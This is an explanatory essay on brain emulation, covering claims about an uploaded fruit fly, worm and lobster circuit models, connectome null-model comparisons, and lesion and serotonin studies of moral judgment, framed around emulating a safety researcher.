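Some of the errors had identifiable causes. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. In a real brain, many neurons fire all the time, and silencing one can let another fire. The model therefore missed a neuron called Phantom, which probably triggers feeding by inhibiting an inhibitor. It also missed one called Usnea, which seems to work through slower chemical signals that a wiring diagram doesn't show.

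### What the 91 percent measured

Michael Andregg, Eon's chief executive, announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026) that "the uploaded fly has 91% behavior accuracy". He wrote that this took only the connections, their strengths, a list of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and the simple spiking rule. He acknowledged that the fly couldn't form long-term memories. He described the human uploads he hopes will follow as "aligned, with your values, memories, relationships, and moral intuitions".

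His post gives no source for the 91 percent, but the figure matches one from 2024. Shiu and colleagues tested 164 of their model's predictions, and 91 percent agreed with experiments. The predictions were about which neurons respond to a taste or a touch, and which ones a fly needs to extend its proboscis. The model had no body at the time, so the figure can't measure how the virtual fly walked, cleaned itself or found food.

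Wissner-Gross, an Eon co-founder, gave a different figure in his announcement, which General_Effort reposted as *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*. He wrote that the 2024 model was 95 percent accurate and that it was disembodied. The 95 percent figure probably comes from the larger test, in which the model was right about 101 of the 106 neuron types.

Even as a score for the brain model, 95 percent is less impressive than it sounds. Only 14 of the 106 types made flies extend the proboscis, so a program that always predicted "no extension" would have been right 92 times, or 87 percent. Shiu and colleagues reported that the model's accuracy on predictions outside this test was 84 percent.

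The experiments also used different flies from the one whose brain was mapped, so they tested what flies have in common. A model could score 100 percent without preserving anything peculiar to the original fly. A similar test of the safety researcher's emulation would check that it pulls its hand away from a hot stove, but her colleagues would want to know whether it would still refuse to sign.

### A body trained to walk

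Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) appeared two days after Andregg's post and was much more cautious. It explains that the team joined the 2024 brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. Brain and body exchanged signals every 15 milliseconds:

1. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar or dust landing on an antenna, activated the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
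2. The brain model calculated which neurons fired next.
3. The program read a handful of neurons that carry commands out of the brain. One set the walking speed, two steered, and others started cleaning or eating.
4. Separate programs called controllers turned these commands into movements of the joints, which changed what the fly sensed.

In a real fly, more than a thousand neurons carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord, which determines how each leg should move. FlyWire doesn't include the nerve cord, so Eon used slightly modified versions of NeuroMechFly's walking controllers, which had learned by imitating the walking of real flies. The team chose by hand how strongly each brain signal should affect the body.

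The fly's visual system was a second brain model. Its wiring came from a connectome, but the model's makers set the unknown parameters by training it on a visual task. Eon called the model's activity "somewhat decorative" because it had little influence on the fly's behavior.

Eon compared its method to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. This is reasonable for predicting where the car will go. But the video of the fly was no evidence that its brain could produce a step, just as a video of a car driving smoothly is no evidence that the driver knows how an engine works.

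The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, makes this objection at length in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. It argues that a body with ready-made movements can turn almost any signal into something that looks like behavior. The virtual world may also have offered only one sensible action at a time. A program with three rules (clean when dusty, eat when touching sugar, otherwise walk toward food) could probably have produced much the same video.

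The brain model may still have selected the behavior, even if it didn't carry it out. Mixing something bitter into the sugar would have tested this better. The 2024 model predicts that a strong bitter taste stops feeding, whereas a program with the three rules would keep the fly eating.

### A worm brain on six legs

Bingni Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, had started a related project the previous December. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, she hurried to include it in a conference talk after Eon's video came out and worked on the paper during the flight. The paper appeared online two weeks after Eon's announcement, and the journal *eLife* published it with reviews in August.

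In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a simulated fly body to the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. The worm has 302 neurons and no legs, and moves by wriggling. As in the fly model, the team set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses and left it fixed.

The fly's body had 148 sensors that measured the angles of its legs and trunk and how fast those angles were changing. The team fed these signals into the worm's 82 sensory neurons in random combinations, ignoring what each neuron does in a worm. An artificial neural network called a decoder then compressed the activity of the worm's motor neurons into 16 numbers and turned them into commands for 42 simulated motors in the legs. The team trained the decoder by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the legs moved like those of real flies.

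The resulting creature walked very much like a fly. The worm's brain was 500 times smaller than a fly's and came from an animal that doesn't walk, but this hardly mattered because all the learning took place in the decoder.

A simplified example shows how a decoder can make use of the wrong brain. Once the legs are moving, their sensors send rhythmic signals into the worm's neurons, so the neurons' activity becomes rhythmic too. Suppose one neuron's activity follows a smooth wave that peaks at the start of each stride, and another's follows the same wave a quarter of a stride later. The decoder can mix them to make a wave that peaks at any other moment:

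cos(*x* − 60°) = 0.5 × cos(*x*) + 0.87 × cos(*x* − 90°)

*x* runs from 0° to 360° over a stride, so adding half of the first signal to 0.87 of the second gives a signal that peaks a sixth of a stride after the first. By mixing the two in other proportions, the decoder could time the push of every leg. It needs the worm's neurons only to supply varied signals that keep pace with the body. Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network would have done just as well.

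| Part | Eon's fly | The digital sphinx |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | Fly connectome, untrained | Worm connectome, untrained |
| Senses to brain | Matched to the fly's own sensory neurons | Random |
| Brain to body | A few neurons, linked by hand | Trained decoder |
| Leg movements | Controllers trained to imitate flies | The same trained decoder |

The sphinx shows that realistic walking is very weak evidence that a brain model is right. It doesn't prove that Eon's brain model did nothing, since Eon's fly was more realistic than the sphinx in several ways.

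Philip Shiu, first author on the 2024 paper, had become Eon's head of engineering. He told The Transmitter it was fair to say "that this is not a full blown copy of a fly". He said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model, and that the company had partly wanted to show that such work was exciting and no longer science fiction.

### The missing random network

The reviewers of *The digital sphinx* agreed with its warning but wanted better evidence for its explanation. One reviewer asked Brunton and colleagues to replace the worm's brain with a randomly connected network, which they hadn't tried, or to shuffle the worm's connections. If the shuffled version had walked badly, the worm's wiring would have been contributing something.

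Two reviewers suspected that walking was an easy behavior to reproduce. Wriggling, like walking, needs rhythmic signals, so the decoder might have been using a rhythm that the worm's circuits really produce. One of the reviewers expected that getting a worm's brain to steer a fly by sight would be harder.

The same reviewer noted that everybody knew the sphinx was meaningless because its makers had put a worm's brain in a fly. The reviewer's more troublesome question was how they could have told from the finished model whether the brain was doing anything if they had used a fly's brain and connected the senses properly. The paper recommends basing models on biology and testing their predictions in experiments, but it doesn't explain how to spot a meaningless model that looks plausible.

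Training a brain model isn't always a mistake. Another reviewer pointed out that modelers defend it as a substitute for the tuning a real nervous system goes through as an animal develops. But it is difficult to tune a model this way without also teaching it the behavior that was supposed to show that the model was accurate.

### Flies that play Doom

In September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published the wiring of a male fly's brain and nerve cord together in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. The map contains more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, according to Januszewski and Jain (2026) in *A connectomics milestone*. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* estimates that the reconstruction took 44 years of human labor. Because the map includes the nerve cord, modelers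 could trace signals from the brain to the neurons that drive the legs, which Eon couldn't do with FlyWire.

The data were free to download. A week later, *Google mapped the brain and nervous system of a fruit fly* (Bentley, 2026) reported that engineers had connected the fly's brain to the video games Doom, Super Mario 64 and Beat Saber. By the end of the month, *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome* (Webb, 2026) linked to a list of hundreds of demonstrations, including a fly that lives on a computer desktop.

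The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault looked at how they worked in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) and found that most of those with published code didn't use the connectome to get from sensation to movement. In Beat Saber, a player slices blocks in time with music. The maker of the fly that played it said the fly had trained too heavily on a single song, couldn't play others and made little use of what it saw. The table of sums has the same weakness, since it can't answer 100 + 5 without an entry for it.

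Other demonstrations put a flexible trained program on top of the connectome, or used training to change the strengths of the connectome's connections. Mineault wrote that in these cases the connectome was "beside the point".

Training can make a fly's wiring do things that no fly does. In *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026), researchers kept the pattern of connections from a whole fly connectome but let training set each connection's strength. The network learned to add numbers such as 38 and 45, but this doesn't show that flies can add.

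Real wiring may still make training easier. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, trained a network with the fly's wiring to move a fly's body, and it needed less training than networks with other layouts. But the choice of comparison can affect such results. In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026), a network based on the fly's visual system seemed to do better with real wiring than with random wiring. The result changed substantially when the researchers removed a difference in how the networks started and used random networks in which every neuron kept its original number of connections.

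### When the wiring does the work

Researchers can avoid these difficulties by comparing the real wiring with rewired versions, without training either. In *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this with the leg circuits of two male flies, one of them from the new map. They stimulated two neurons that start a fly walking and recorded the output to opposing muscles, such as those that bend and straighten a joint.

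The reviewers of the sphinx were right to suspect that rhythm was easy to produce. Of the 30 rewired networks for each fly, 9 were at least as rhythmic as the real network for one fly and 14 for the other. But opposing muscles also have to take turns. Guan and colleagues scored this on a scale where 1 means perfect alternation and a negative number means that the muscles tend to pull together. The first fly's real network scored 0.31, and none of its rewired networks scored above 0.15. The second fly's real network scored 0.17, and none of its rewired networks scored above 0.09.

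They traced the difference to neurons that excite one muscle group and, through an intermediate neuron, inhibit the opposing group. When they moved about a quarter of the input from one muscle group to the opposing one, the motor neurons still produced a rhythm, but the alternation disappeared. The total input to each motor neuron had hardly changed. The effect was in the same direction in both flies, but it was less clear in the one where fewer motor neurons stayed active.

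*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) comes closer to what Eon had seemed to show. It modeled a female fly's brain and nerve cord, kept the numbers from Shiu's model and connected the network to NeuroMechFly through two fixed rules. The fly reached 95 percent of 32 odor sources. It reached only 18 percent after the network was rewired in a way that preserved each neuron's number of connections and whether it excites or inhibits.

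This is good evidence that the wiring itself guided the fly, at least in the simple task of finding a smell. It also makes the 2024 model more credible, because the same few numbers worked in another fly's brain and in a task nobody had chosen them for.

Comparing a connectome with a rewired network can also be unfair. Park (2026), in *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, used simulated evolution to improve virtual animals that searched for food. Those with a simplified fly connectome did no better than those with randomized wiring, and by the last test they had fallen behind. But randomizing the wiring sent almost 11 percent of the output from the smell neurons straight to neurons that command movement, compared with about 0.01 percent in the fly. These shortcuts may have made the task easier.

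Researchers can also look inside a model. A ring of neurons in the fly's brain works as a compass, with a patch of activity that moves around the ring as the fly turns. In a pilot experiment for *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026), researchers trained models of this circuit to remember a heading. Over 40 time steps, models with thoroughly shuffled wiring remembered it as well as those with real wiring. But the activity formed a ring in all four successfully trained models with real wiring and in none of the 12 with shuffled wiring.

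This partly answers the reviewer who asked how to recognize a meaningless model without knowing in advance. Anyone who checked only the headings would have judged both kinds of model equally good. The researchers could tell them apart because they knew what activity in a real fly's compass looks like, but nobody has a comparable description of the activity behind a refusal to sign.

Evidence from flies may also make wiring seem more informative than it would be for a person. Mineault notes that fly brains are very similar to one another and that their wiring determines much of what they do, whereas learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex. The researcher learned most of what the laboratory values in her, so a model that correctly reproduced the wiring typical of human brains could still lack what she learned.

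### An emulated brain with a trained writer

Suppose engineers have emulated the researcher's brain but can't work out how its activity would control her hands or voice. They could train a language model to write her reports from the activity of the simulated neurons. They would show the emulation each of her old files and reward the language model for producing the report she wrote.

The language model would then be an imitator. To write a good report, it would need signals that varied with the contents of the file, and a badly wrong emulation might supply those, just as the worm's brain supplied a rhythm. The laboratory might call the whole system an emulation and trust it because it shared her mechanism, even though the language model, which decided what to write, did not.

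The engineers could run the comparison that was missing from the sphinx by shuffling the connections in the emulated brain, training a new language model in the same way, and giving both systems files that neither had seen. If the shuffled system's reports were as good as the original's, the original's reports would be no evidence that the researcher's wiring was responsible for them.

The engineers would have to choose the files carefully, because both versions might do well on routine work just by approving everything. On a file she would have refused to sign, the emulated neurons might respond just as hers would have, but the language model might still approve it because it had learned from so few refusals.

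## What the nematode worm's wiring diagram leaves out

An emulation of the researcher could respond wrongly if its makers knew only how her neurons were connected, even if no trained language model wrote its reports. Biologists have worked on this problem longest in *C. elegans*, the worm whose nervous system Brunton's team attached to a fly's body. They have had its wiring diagram since 1986, but no simulation has yet done everything a living worm does or reproduced what one particular worm had learned.

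The diagram took 15 years to make. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the team's computer had 64 kilobytes of memory and wasn't powerful enough, so people traced the neurons on printed photographs with colored pens. The usual count is 302 neurons, though Zanichelli and colleagues give 300. The team found about 5,000 chemical synapses between neurons, 2,000 connections to muscles, and 600 gap junctions, where electric current passes directly from one cell to the next.

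The diagram combines parts of five worms, so it isn't a map of any one of them. Researchers have since mapped individual worms and found that as many as 40 to 50 percent of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. Nobody knows how much these differences matter to a simulation.

### A simulated worm that finds food

Davidad led Nemaload, an early attempt to emulate the worm, from 2011 to 2013. Volunteers started another, OpenWorm, at about the same time. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that the tools for stimulating and recording many neurons in a wriggling animal were still immature, so neither project could get the data it needed. OpenWorm's virtual worm can crawl, but in the version its developers described in 2018, signals passed from the neurons to the body but not back.

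BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, simulates signals going both ways between the worm's brain and body. The virtual worm senses the concentration of food around it, and 96 simulated muscles move it toward the food in a realistic zigzag. The National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* describes it as a simulation of all 302 neurons, but Zanichelli and colleagues count 136. Each simulated neuron is divided into many segments less than 2 micrometers long, whereas the fly model in Eon's video had a single voltage per neuron. BAAIWorm also includes 14 types of ion channel, the proteins that let current through a cell's membrane.

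The team inferred much of this detail. It checked its model neurons against electrical recordings from five real neurons, and estimated the values for the rest by grouping neurons with similar functions. It then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from living worms. That resemblance is poor evidence that any particular synapse is right, because the team chose the values to produce it. The simulated neurons contribute to the movement, since the simulated worm moved forward less well when the team removed their branches or the connections between them.

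BAAIWorm has simplified senses and reproduces only one behavior. Another model, modWorm, uses the complete connectome and moves forward or backward in response to the appropriate stimuli. Its developer describes it in *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning*. An ordinary computer can simulate a worm, so computing power doesn't limit these projects. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) uses a specialized chip, but better hardware can't supply missing measurements.

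Other researchers have imitated the worm's brain activity without using the wiring diagram. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the neurons would do next. The networks' predictions were good for up to about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues report that extending this to about two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

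### What the photographs don't show

A wiring diagram doesn't show whether each synapse excites or inhibits the cell it reaches. Suppose the smell of food excites one neuron, which excites a second, which connects to a third that makes the worm back up. The worm backs away from the food if the second neuron excites the third, but stops backing up and approaches the food if the second inhibits the third. The diagram is the same in both cases. A synapse's effect depends partly on the receptors in the receiving cell, which are barely visible in electron microscope images.

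The strength of a synapse is also uncertain. Modelers often estimate it from the synapse's size, for example by counting how many consecutive slices of tissue it spans. But synapses that look alike can behave differently, and some produce no response.

Modelers also need to know how each cell responds to the signals it receives. Suppose a neuron excites itself through one synapse, and at each step its activity is its previous activity multiplied by a fixed number, its gain. If its activity starts at 1, then after 20 steps it will be 0.12 with a gain of 0.9, 1 with a gain of 1, and 6.7 with a gain of 1.1. So the same wiring can lose, store or amplify a signal, depending on the gain. Electrodes can measure a worm neuron's response precisely, but only in one or a few cells at a time, and only in a worm that experimenters have cut open and immobilized.

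Some signals don't use synapses. A *neuromodulator* is a chemical, such as serotonin or dopamine, that changes how whole populations of neurons respond. Many neuromodulators spread through tissue and affect cells that have no synapse with the cell that released them. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that often work this way. Zanichelli and colleagues found no worm simulation that includes any of them.

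Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often traveled differently from what the wiring diagram predicted, because some bypassed the synapses. Neuroscience News' *Neuromodulators Organize Sequential Brain Activity Patterns* covers a 2026 MIT study of neuromodulators, chemicals that can carry signals outside synapses. The study linked them to the order in which neurons become active as a worm follows or avoids a smell.

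Finally, a diagram shows the brain at one moment. The synapses, cell responses and neuromodulators together determine the worm's *forward dynamics*, or how its neurons respond to inputs over milliseconds to seconds, given their present state. A worm can also learn to seek a smell that came with food, so a simulation needs *update rules*, which describe how experience changes synapses and cells over minutes to weeks. A scan of the researcher's brain might capture what she had learned from thirty years of reviews, but not how the next review would change it.

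### Twenty million lobster circuits

Modelers usually fill these gaps by choosing values that make the simulation match recordings. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) showed that such a match can reveal little about the true values. They modeled a circuit in the lobster's stomach in which three groups of neurons fire in turn to produce a rhythm.

Their simplified version had three neurons and seven synapses. They tried five or six strengths for each synapse, from zero to strong enough to overwhelm the receiving cell, and five or six versions of each neuron. The number of possible circuits was

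5<sup>6</sup> × 6<sup>4</sup> = 20,250,000

and they simulated all of them. About 20 percent produced bursts of activity in the right order. The team then checked 15 features of each rhythm, such as the length of each burst, against the normal range in 99 real lobsters. On all 15, 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 percent, fell within the range.

These circuits had little else in common. Six of the seven synapses could have any of the strengths tested, and every combination of neurons appeared at least once. In one group of 633 circuits, all 15 features were within 10 percent of a single reference circuit's, yet most synapses still varied over the full range. Wiring and synapse strengths didn't determine the rhythm either. Circuits with identical synapses but different neurons produced very different rhythms, and in some of these circuits two of the three neurons never fired.

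If many settings work, engineers building an emulation may not need to get every value exactly right. But circuits that behave alike under ordinary conditions may respond differently when conditions change. Suppose a rhythm depends on the strength of a synapse multiplied by the sensitivity of the receiving cell. A strength of 2 and a sensitivity of 3 give 6, and so do a strength of 6 and a sensitivity of 1. If a neuromodulator then raises the sensitivity by 1, the product rises to 8 in the first circuit and 12 in the second.

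Prinz and colleagues note that the real circuit produces different rhythms under different neuromodulators, so a model that had to reproduce all of them might have fewer possible settings. Similarly, many emulations of the researcher might fit recordings of her on quiet afternoons, but they might predict different behavior when the director is standing in her office.

A later study of the same circuit, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, built 100 models that produced similar rhythms with different settings. The models tolerated changes to their synapses better than changes to the neurons' own electrical properties. This is a difficulty for anyone working from a connectome, which gives much more information about the synapses than about those properties.

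### Recording some of the neurons

Recordings are much more informative when combined with a wiring diagram. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, tested this with pairs of artificial networks. In each pair, a teacher network represented a real brain, and a student network had the teacher's connections but not the individual settings of its neurons, such as their gains. They trained the student to match the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it could predict the activity of the others.

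Beiran's *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* reports that two networks with the same connectome often behaved differently. But when a "student" network had the same connectome as a "teacher" network, training it on recordings from a small number of the teacher's neurons let it predict the activity of the unrecorded ones well above chance. A student without the teacher's connectome couldn't do this.

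The number of recordings needed varies between brains. In the networks that Beiran and Litwin-Kumar tested, the minimum depended on the *dimensionality* of the activity, meaning how many independent patterns combine to produce it, not the number of neurons. One network was based on the fly's compass. Two coordinates specify where the compass's patch of activity is, whether its ring has 50 neurons or 5,000, so a few recordings can reveal a lot.

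Surgical teams can record about 100 neurons in a person. Even that few might help a great deal if the activity behind the researcher's judgment combined only a few patterns, but nobody knows whether it does. Recordings from routine reviews might also lack the patterns that occur when she refuses to sign. Matching a student network to its teacher is also easier than matching an emulation to a brain, because the student and teacher use the same kind of equations. If real neurons respond to a neuropeptide that the emulation's equations omit, no choice of gains will fully compensate for the omission.

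### Eleven levels of description

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap lists eleven levels at which a program could describe a brain, from coarse to fine:

1. computational modules, such as memory or language
2. brain regions and the connections between them
3. the average activity of populations of neurons
4. individual neurons that fire spikes, with synapses that change
5. the electrical behavior of each part of a neuron, including its ion channels
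6. concentrations of transmitters and other small molecules
7. concentrations of proteins, and how active each gene is
8. the states of protein complexes
9. where those complexes are in the cell
10. the random behavior of single molecules
11. quantum effects

In an informal poll at the workshop that led to the roadmap, most participants expected a level from 4 to 6 to be sufficient. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and another two thought an emulation might need parts of levels 8 and 9, at least at first. On this scale, Shiu's fly model is roughly at level 4 and BAAIWorm at level 5, while a worm simulation with neuropeptides would need level 6.

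Zanichelli and colleagues leave open what level of detail an emulation needs. They consider this a strictly empirical question, and recommend collecting wiring, molecular and activity data from the same individual worms, fish and flies to answer it. Their caution seems right, since the workshop participants had no working emulation of any animal to guide them, and researchers still don't.

Byrnes's examples show why the question is hard to answer in advance. One is the oxytocin neurons that make a nursing mother's milk flow. A rule that releases a pulse of oxytocin every few minutes while the baby sucks would produce the same effect. Reproducing the pulses from the properties of the cells took decades, even though these cells are unusually easy to reach.

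His other example is the disgust people can develop for food that made them sick. Byrnes says an animal learns to avoid a taste if nausea follows a few hours later, but not if it follows within minutes or after several days. He cites a 2015 study by Adaikkan and Rosenblum that seems to explain the delay. A new taste sets off two chemical changes in neurons of the insular cortex, a region involved in taste. Both begin within 15 to 30 minutes. One ends after about three hours and the other after about eight. An experimenter who assumed that a neuron's response depended only on the past few seconds might find that the same input had different effects at noon and at five o'clock, for no apparent reason.

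It doesn't matter to the laboratory whether the researcher's emulation can develop an aversion to oysters. But Byrnes suspects that a process like the one behind such aversions makes it easier to return to an idea from three hours ago than to one from yesterday. The researcher may depend on that process when something in the morning's file helps her with the file she works on in the afternoon.

The chemical changes in his example happen to proteins, at about level 8. A program might still represent each change by a single number that rises after a new taste and falls over the following hours, provided its programmers knew the process existed. Scientists may therefore have to study a brain in much finer detail than they simulate it.

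### Mandelbaum's dilemma

In *Everything and More* (2022), the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum points out that a connectome omits serotonin, dopamine and hormones, among other things. These chemicals change what neurons do and how people feel, so a mind must depend on something besides its wiring. If emulation requires finer detail, Mandelbaum thinks it would lose much of its appeal, which is that engineers could copy a brain without understanding it.

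The *biological theory* of consciousness, which Mandelbaum associates with Ned Block, holds that experience depends on the brain's particular biological machinery. If so, a program wouldn't feel anything, however accurate it was. The alternative is *subneural functionalism*, which holds that a mind depends on what its parts do, but the relevant parts are smaller than neurons. A program could then have a mind, but its makers would have to copy much more detail. If they had to copy every molecule, Mandelbaum expects the project would be unworkable for a long time.

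He also argues that an emulation without feelings might have no motives, because wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way. Without desires, it might not have beliefs either. Emulations like that would be "giant calculators" that nobody knew how to control, and they couldn't care about people outside the building.

This is a strong argument against a program that contains only a connectome, but Davidad never proposed such a program. If a program also reproduced everything serotonin and dopamine do to the researcher's neurons, its simulated neurons would fire as hers did, and it would refuse to sign when she would have, whether or not it felt anything. To show that it would act differently, Mandelbaum would have to show that feelings affect behavior in some way the program left out.

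Subneural functionalism also doesn't require copying every molecule. The worm has about 150 types of neuropeptide receptor, so a table of which ones each of its 300 neurons carries would have about 45,000 yes-or-no entries. Filling in the table would take a lot of laboratory work, but it would contain a tiny fraction of the information in a list of the worm's molecules.

### Estimating a synapse from its picture

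Some neuroscientists hope to work out the missing values from better images. In *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) propose training a machine-learning system on paired recordings and scans, similar to Davidad's plan. They would measure how synapses and cells respond to drugs, light and other disturbances, then image the same tissue with its molecules labeled. The system would give a range of likely values for each synapse, because the image won't always be enough to determine a single value.

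There is some evidence that this could work. For some classes of synapse, the synapse's size and the types of cell it connects predict a substantial part of the variation in how strongly the receiving cell responds. Which genes a neuron uses also helps predict its electrical behavior. The researchers would need examples from hundreds of classes of synapse, but they wouldn't have to record every circuit they wanted to simulate. Once the system had learned how the components behave, they could apply it to a brain that nobody had recorded in full.

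The paired data don't exist yet. Kording and colleagues also acknowledge that an image of dead tissue can't show which neuromodulators were active at a given moment, and that some relevant chemical states may vanish after death. They don't know whether a system trained on one species would work on another, which matters for people because most of the experiments would be on animals.

Another way to find missing values is to assume what a circuit does and train a network to do it. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen and colleagues gave a network the wiring of 64 types of cell that help a fly see motion, then trained it to detect motion. It predicted the activity of real neurons that the team hadn't used in training. But some networks trained in the same way detected motion without responding as the fly's cells do. The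 method also requires knowing what the circuit has to accomplish, and nobody can specify the researcher's judgment precisely enough to train a network on it.

Kording and colleagues suggest using the worm to test whether molecular labels improve predictions beyond what the connectome provides. One of them, Davy Deng, says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that the failed attempts to emulate the worm show that wiring alone doesn't contain enough information. But those attempts could also have failed because the modelers used the wiring badly, so the signals that bypass synapses are better evidence.

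A harder test would be to copy what one worm had learned. Experimenters could train a worm to approach a smell and a genetically identical worm to avoid it, scan both, and see whether the two simulations responded differently to the smell. If training had changed the size of certain synapses, the scans might capture the change. But a method that relied mainly on cell type would give both simulations nearly the same synapse values and lose what the worms had learned. The same method would give the researcher's emulation typical synapses where hers had become unusual.

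## What brain injuries and drugs show about values and judgment

Researchers have measured how people make moral choices when their brains have changed in known ways through injury, medicine or disease. These studies can help show how much detail an emulation needs to preserve a person's values. Studies of worms and flies can't, because nobody knows what would count as a value in a worm.

The effects of brain injuries and drugs can test whether a level of description captures enough of the brain. If two brains are alike at some level but the people act differently, that level leaves out something their conduct depends on. Suppose two women had identical wiring, but only one would refuse to sign a dangerous report. The wiring alone wouldn't determine which woman a copy would act like.

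An injury destroys tissue, along with its wiring and chemistry. A drug can change the brain's chemistry within hours and leave the wiring almost unchanged. Dementia slowly destroys both cells and connections. Nobody mapped the connectomes of the people in these studies, so any conclusion about their wiring is inferred from the known effects of the injury, drug or disease.

### Six patients and a runaway boxcar

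The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain, helps produce emotions, especially social ones such as guilt. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007), Koenigs, Young and colleagues gave 50 written scenarios to six people who had lost tissue in this region on both sides as adults, because of a tumor operation or a burst blood vessel. They gave the same scenarios to 12 healthy people and 12 people with brain damage elsewhere.

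The six patients had IQs from 84 to 143, and earlier research had found that such patients still know society's moral rules. But their physical reactions to disturbing pictures were abnormally weak. A psychologist who interviewed them and read their relatives' reports rated five of the six as severely impaired in empathy, embarrassment and guilt.

In 21 of the scenarios, someone could achieve a goal by directly harming another person. Eight posed easy questions, such as whether to abandon a baby to avoid caring for it. The patients rejected the harmful action in all eight, as almost everyone else did. The other 13 posed harder questions, such as whether to push one person off a bridge to stop a runaway boxcar from hitting five. In each of these, a larger share of the patients approved the harmful action than in either comparison group.

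The patients' odds of approving were 4.7 times those of the healthy group. Odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, so if a healthy person had a 40 percent chance of approving some action, a patient's chance would be about 76 percent. This estimate is very uncertain because there were only six patients, and the difference barely reached statistical significance. Nobody had tested the patients before their injuries, so the study compares them with similar people rather than their former selves.

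Other teams have since found much the same. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists ten studies, including this one, in which people with this damage, other frontal injuries or frontal-lobe dementia were more willing to endorse such sacrifices. A review of lesion studies, *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, adds that patients usually give normal answers to questions that involve no serious bodily harm, such as whether to cheat on taxes. They also tend to judge an action by its outcome and pay little attention to what the person intended.

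Some philosophers would also approve of the push, so doing so isn't necessarily a moral failing. But a copy with a similar fault would no longer answer as the researcher would, and the laboratory's usual checks might not reveal the difference. The copy could pass an intelligence test, recite the safety rules and reject every plainly reckless plan. It might differ from her only in a hard case, such as an urgently needed medicine whose production could injure one technician.

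*The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that hypothetical dilemmas are also a weak guide to conduct. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to split a sum, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. When the same kind of patients played for real money, they rejected unfair offers more often than other people did, which made them seem more emotional. Koenigs and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two effects of the damage, less concern for others and poorer control of anger when provoked.

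### The price of a shock

*Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm in Moral Decision Making* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015) describes a later experiment in which 89 healthy volunteers made moral choices with real money and real pain. Each took either a placebo or one dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that keeps serotonin active for longer at synapses. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew who had taken which.

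While the drug was at its peak, each volunteer made 172 choices between more money with more mildly painful electric shocks and less money with fewer. The shocks would go to the volunteer in some choices and to an anonymous stranger in others, but the volunteer would always get the money. At the end, the experimenters carried out one of the choices.

Volunteers on placebo wanted about 44 pence for each extra shock to the stranger, and those on citalopram wanted 73. For each extra shock to themselves, they wanted 35 pence on placebo and 60 on citalopram. Over the whole experiment, volunteers on citalopram chose to give the stranger an average of 35 fewer shocks than those on placebo.

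The team described each person's choices with a formula. Leaving out an adjustment for how much people dislike losses, the value of accepting *m* more pounds and *s* more shocks is

(1 − κ) × *m* − κ × *s*

κ, the Greek letter kappa, measures how much the person minds causing pain. At 0, she would accept any number of shocks for a profit, and as it approaches 1, she would give up more and more money to prevent a single shock. The two options are equally attractive when the formula gives zero, which happens at a price of κ/(1 − κ) pounds per shock. A price of 44 pence therefore corresponds to a κ of about 0.31, and 73 pence to about 0.42. The drug had no measurable effect on people's pain thresholds or on how much they disliked losses. In this model, then, most of what it did to their choices was to raise one number by about a tenth.

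The same pill was a stronger dose for lighter volunteers, and they showed a larger effect. But different people took the drug and the placebo, so the results show the average difference between two groups, not how much any one person changed.

According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, 24 healthy volunteers in an earlier experiment each took citalopram, a placebo, and a drug that acts on another neuromodulator, norepinephrine, on separate occasions. *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (2010) reports that on citalopram the volunteers were less willing to approve of killing one person to save several, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid. They also rejected fewer unfair offers in the ultimatum game. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex has the opposite effect on both tasks.

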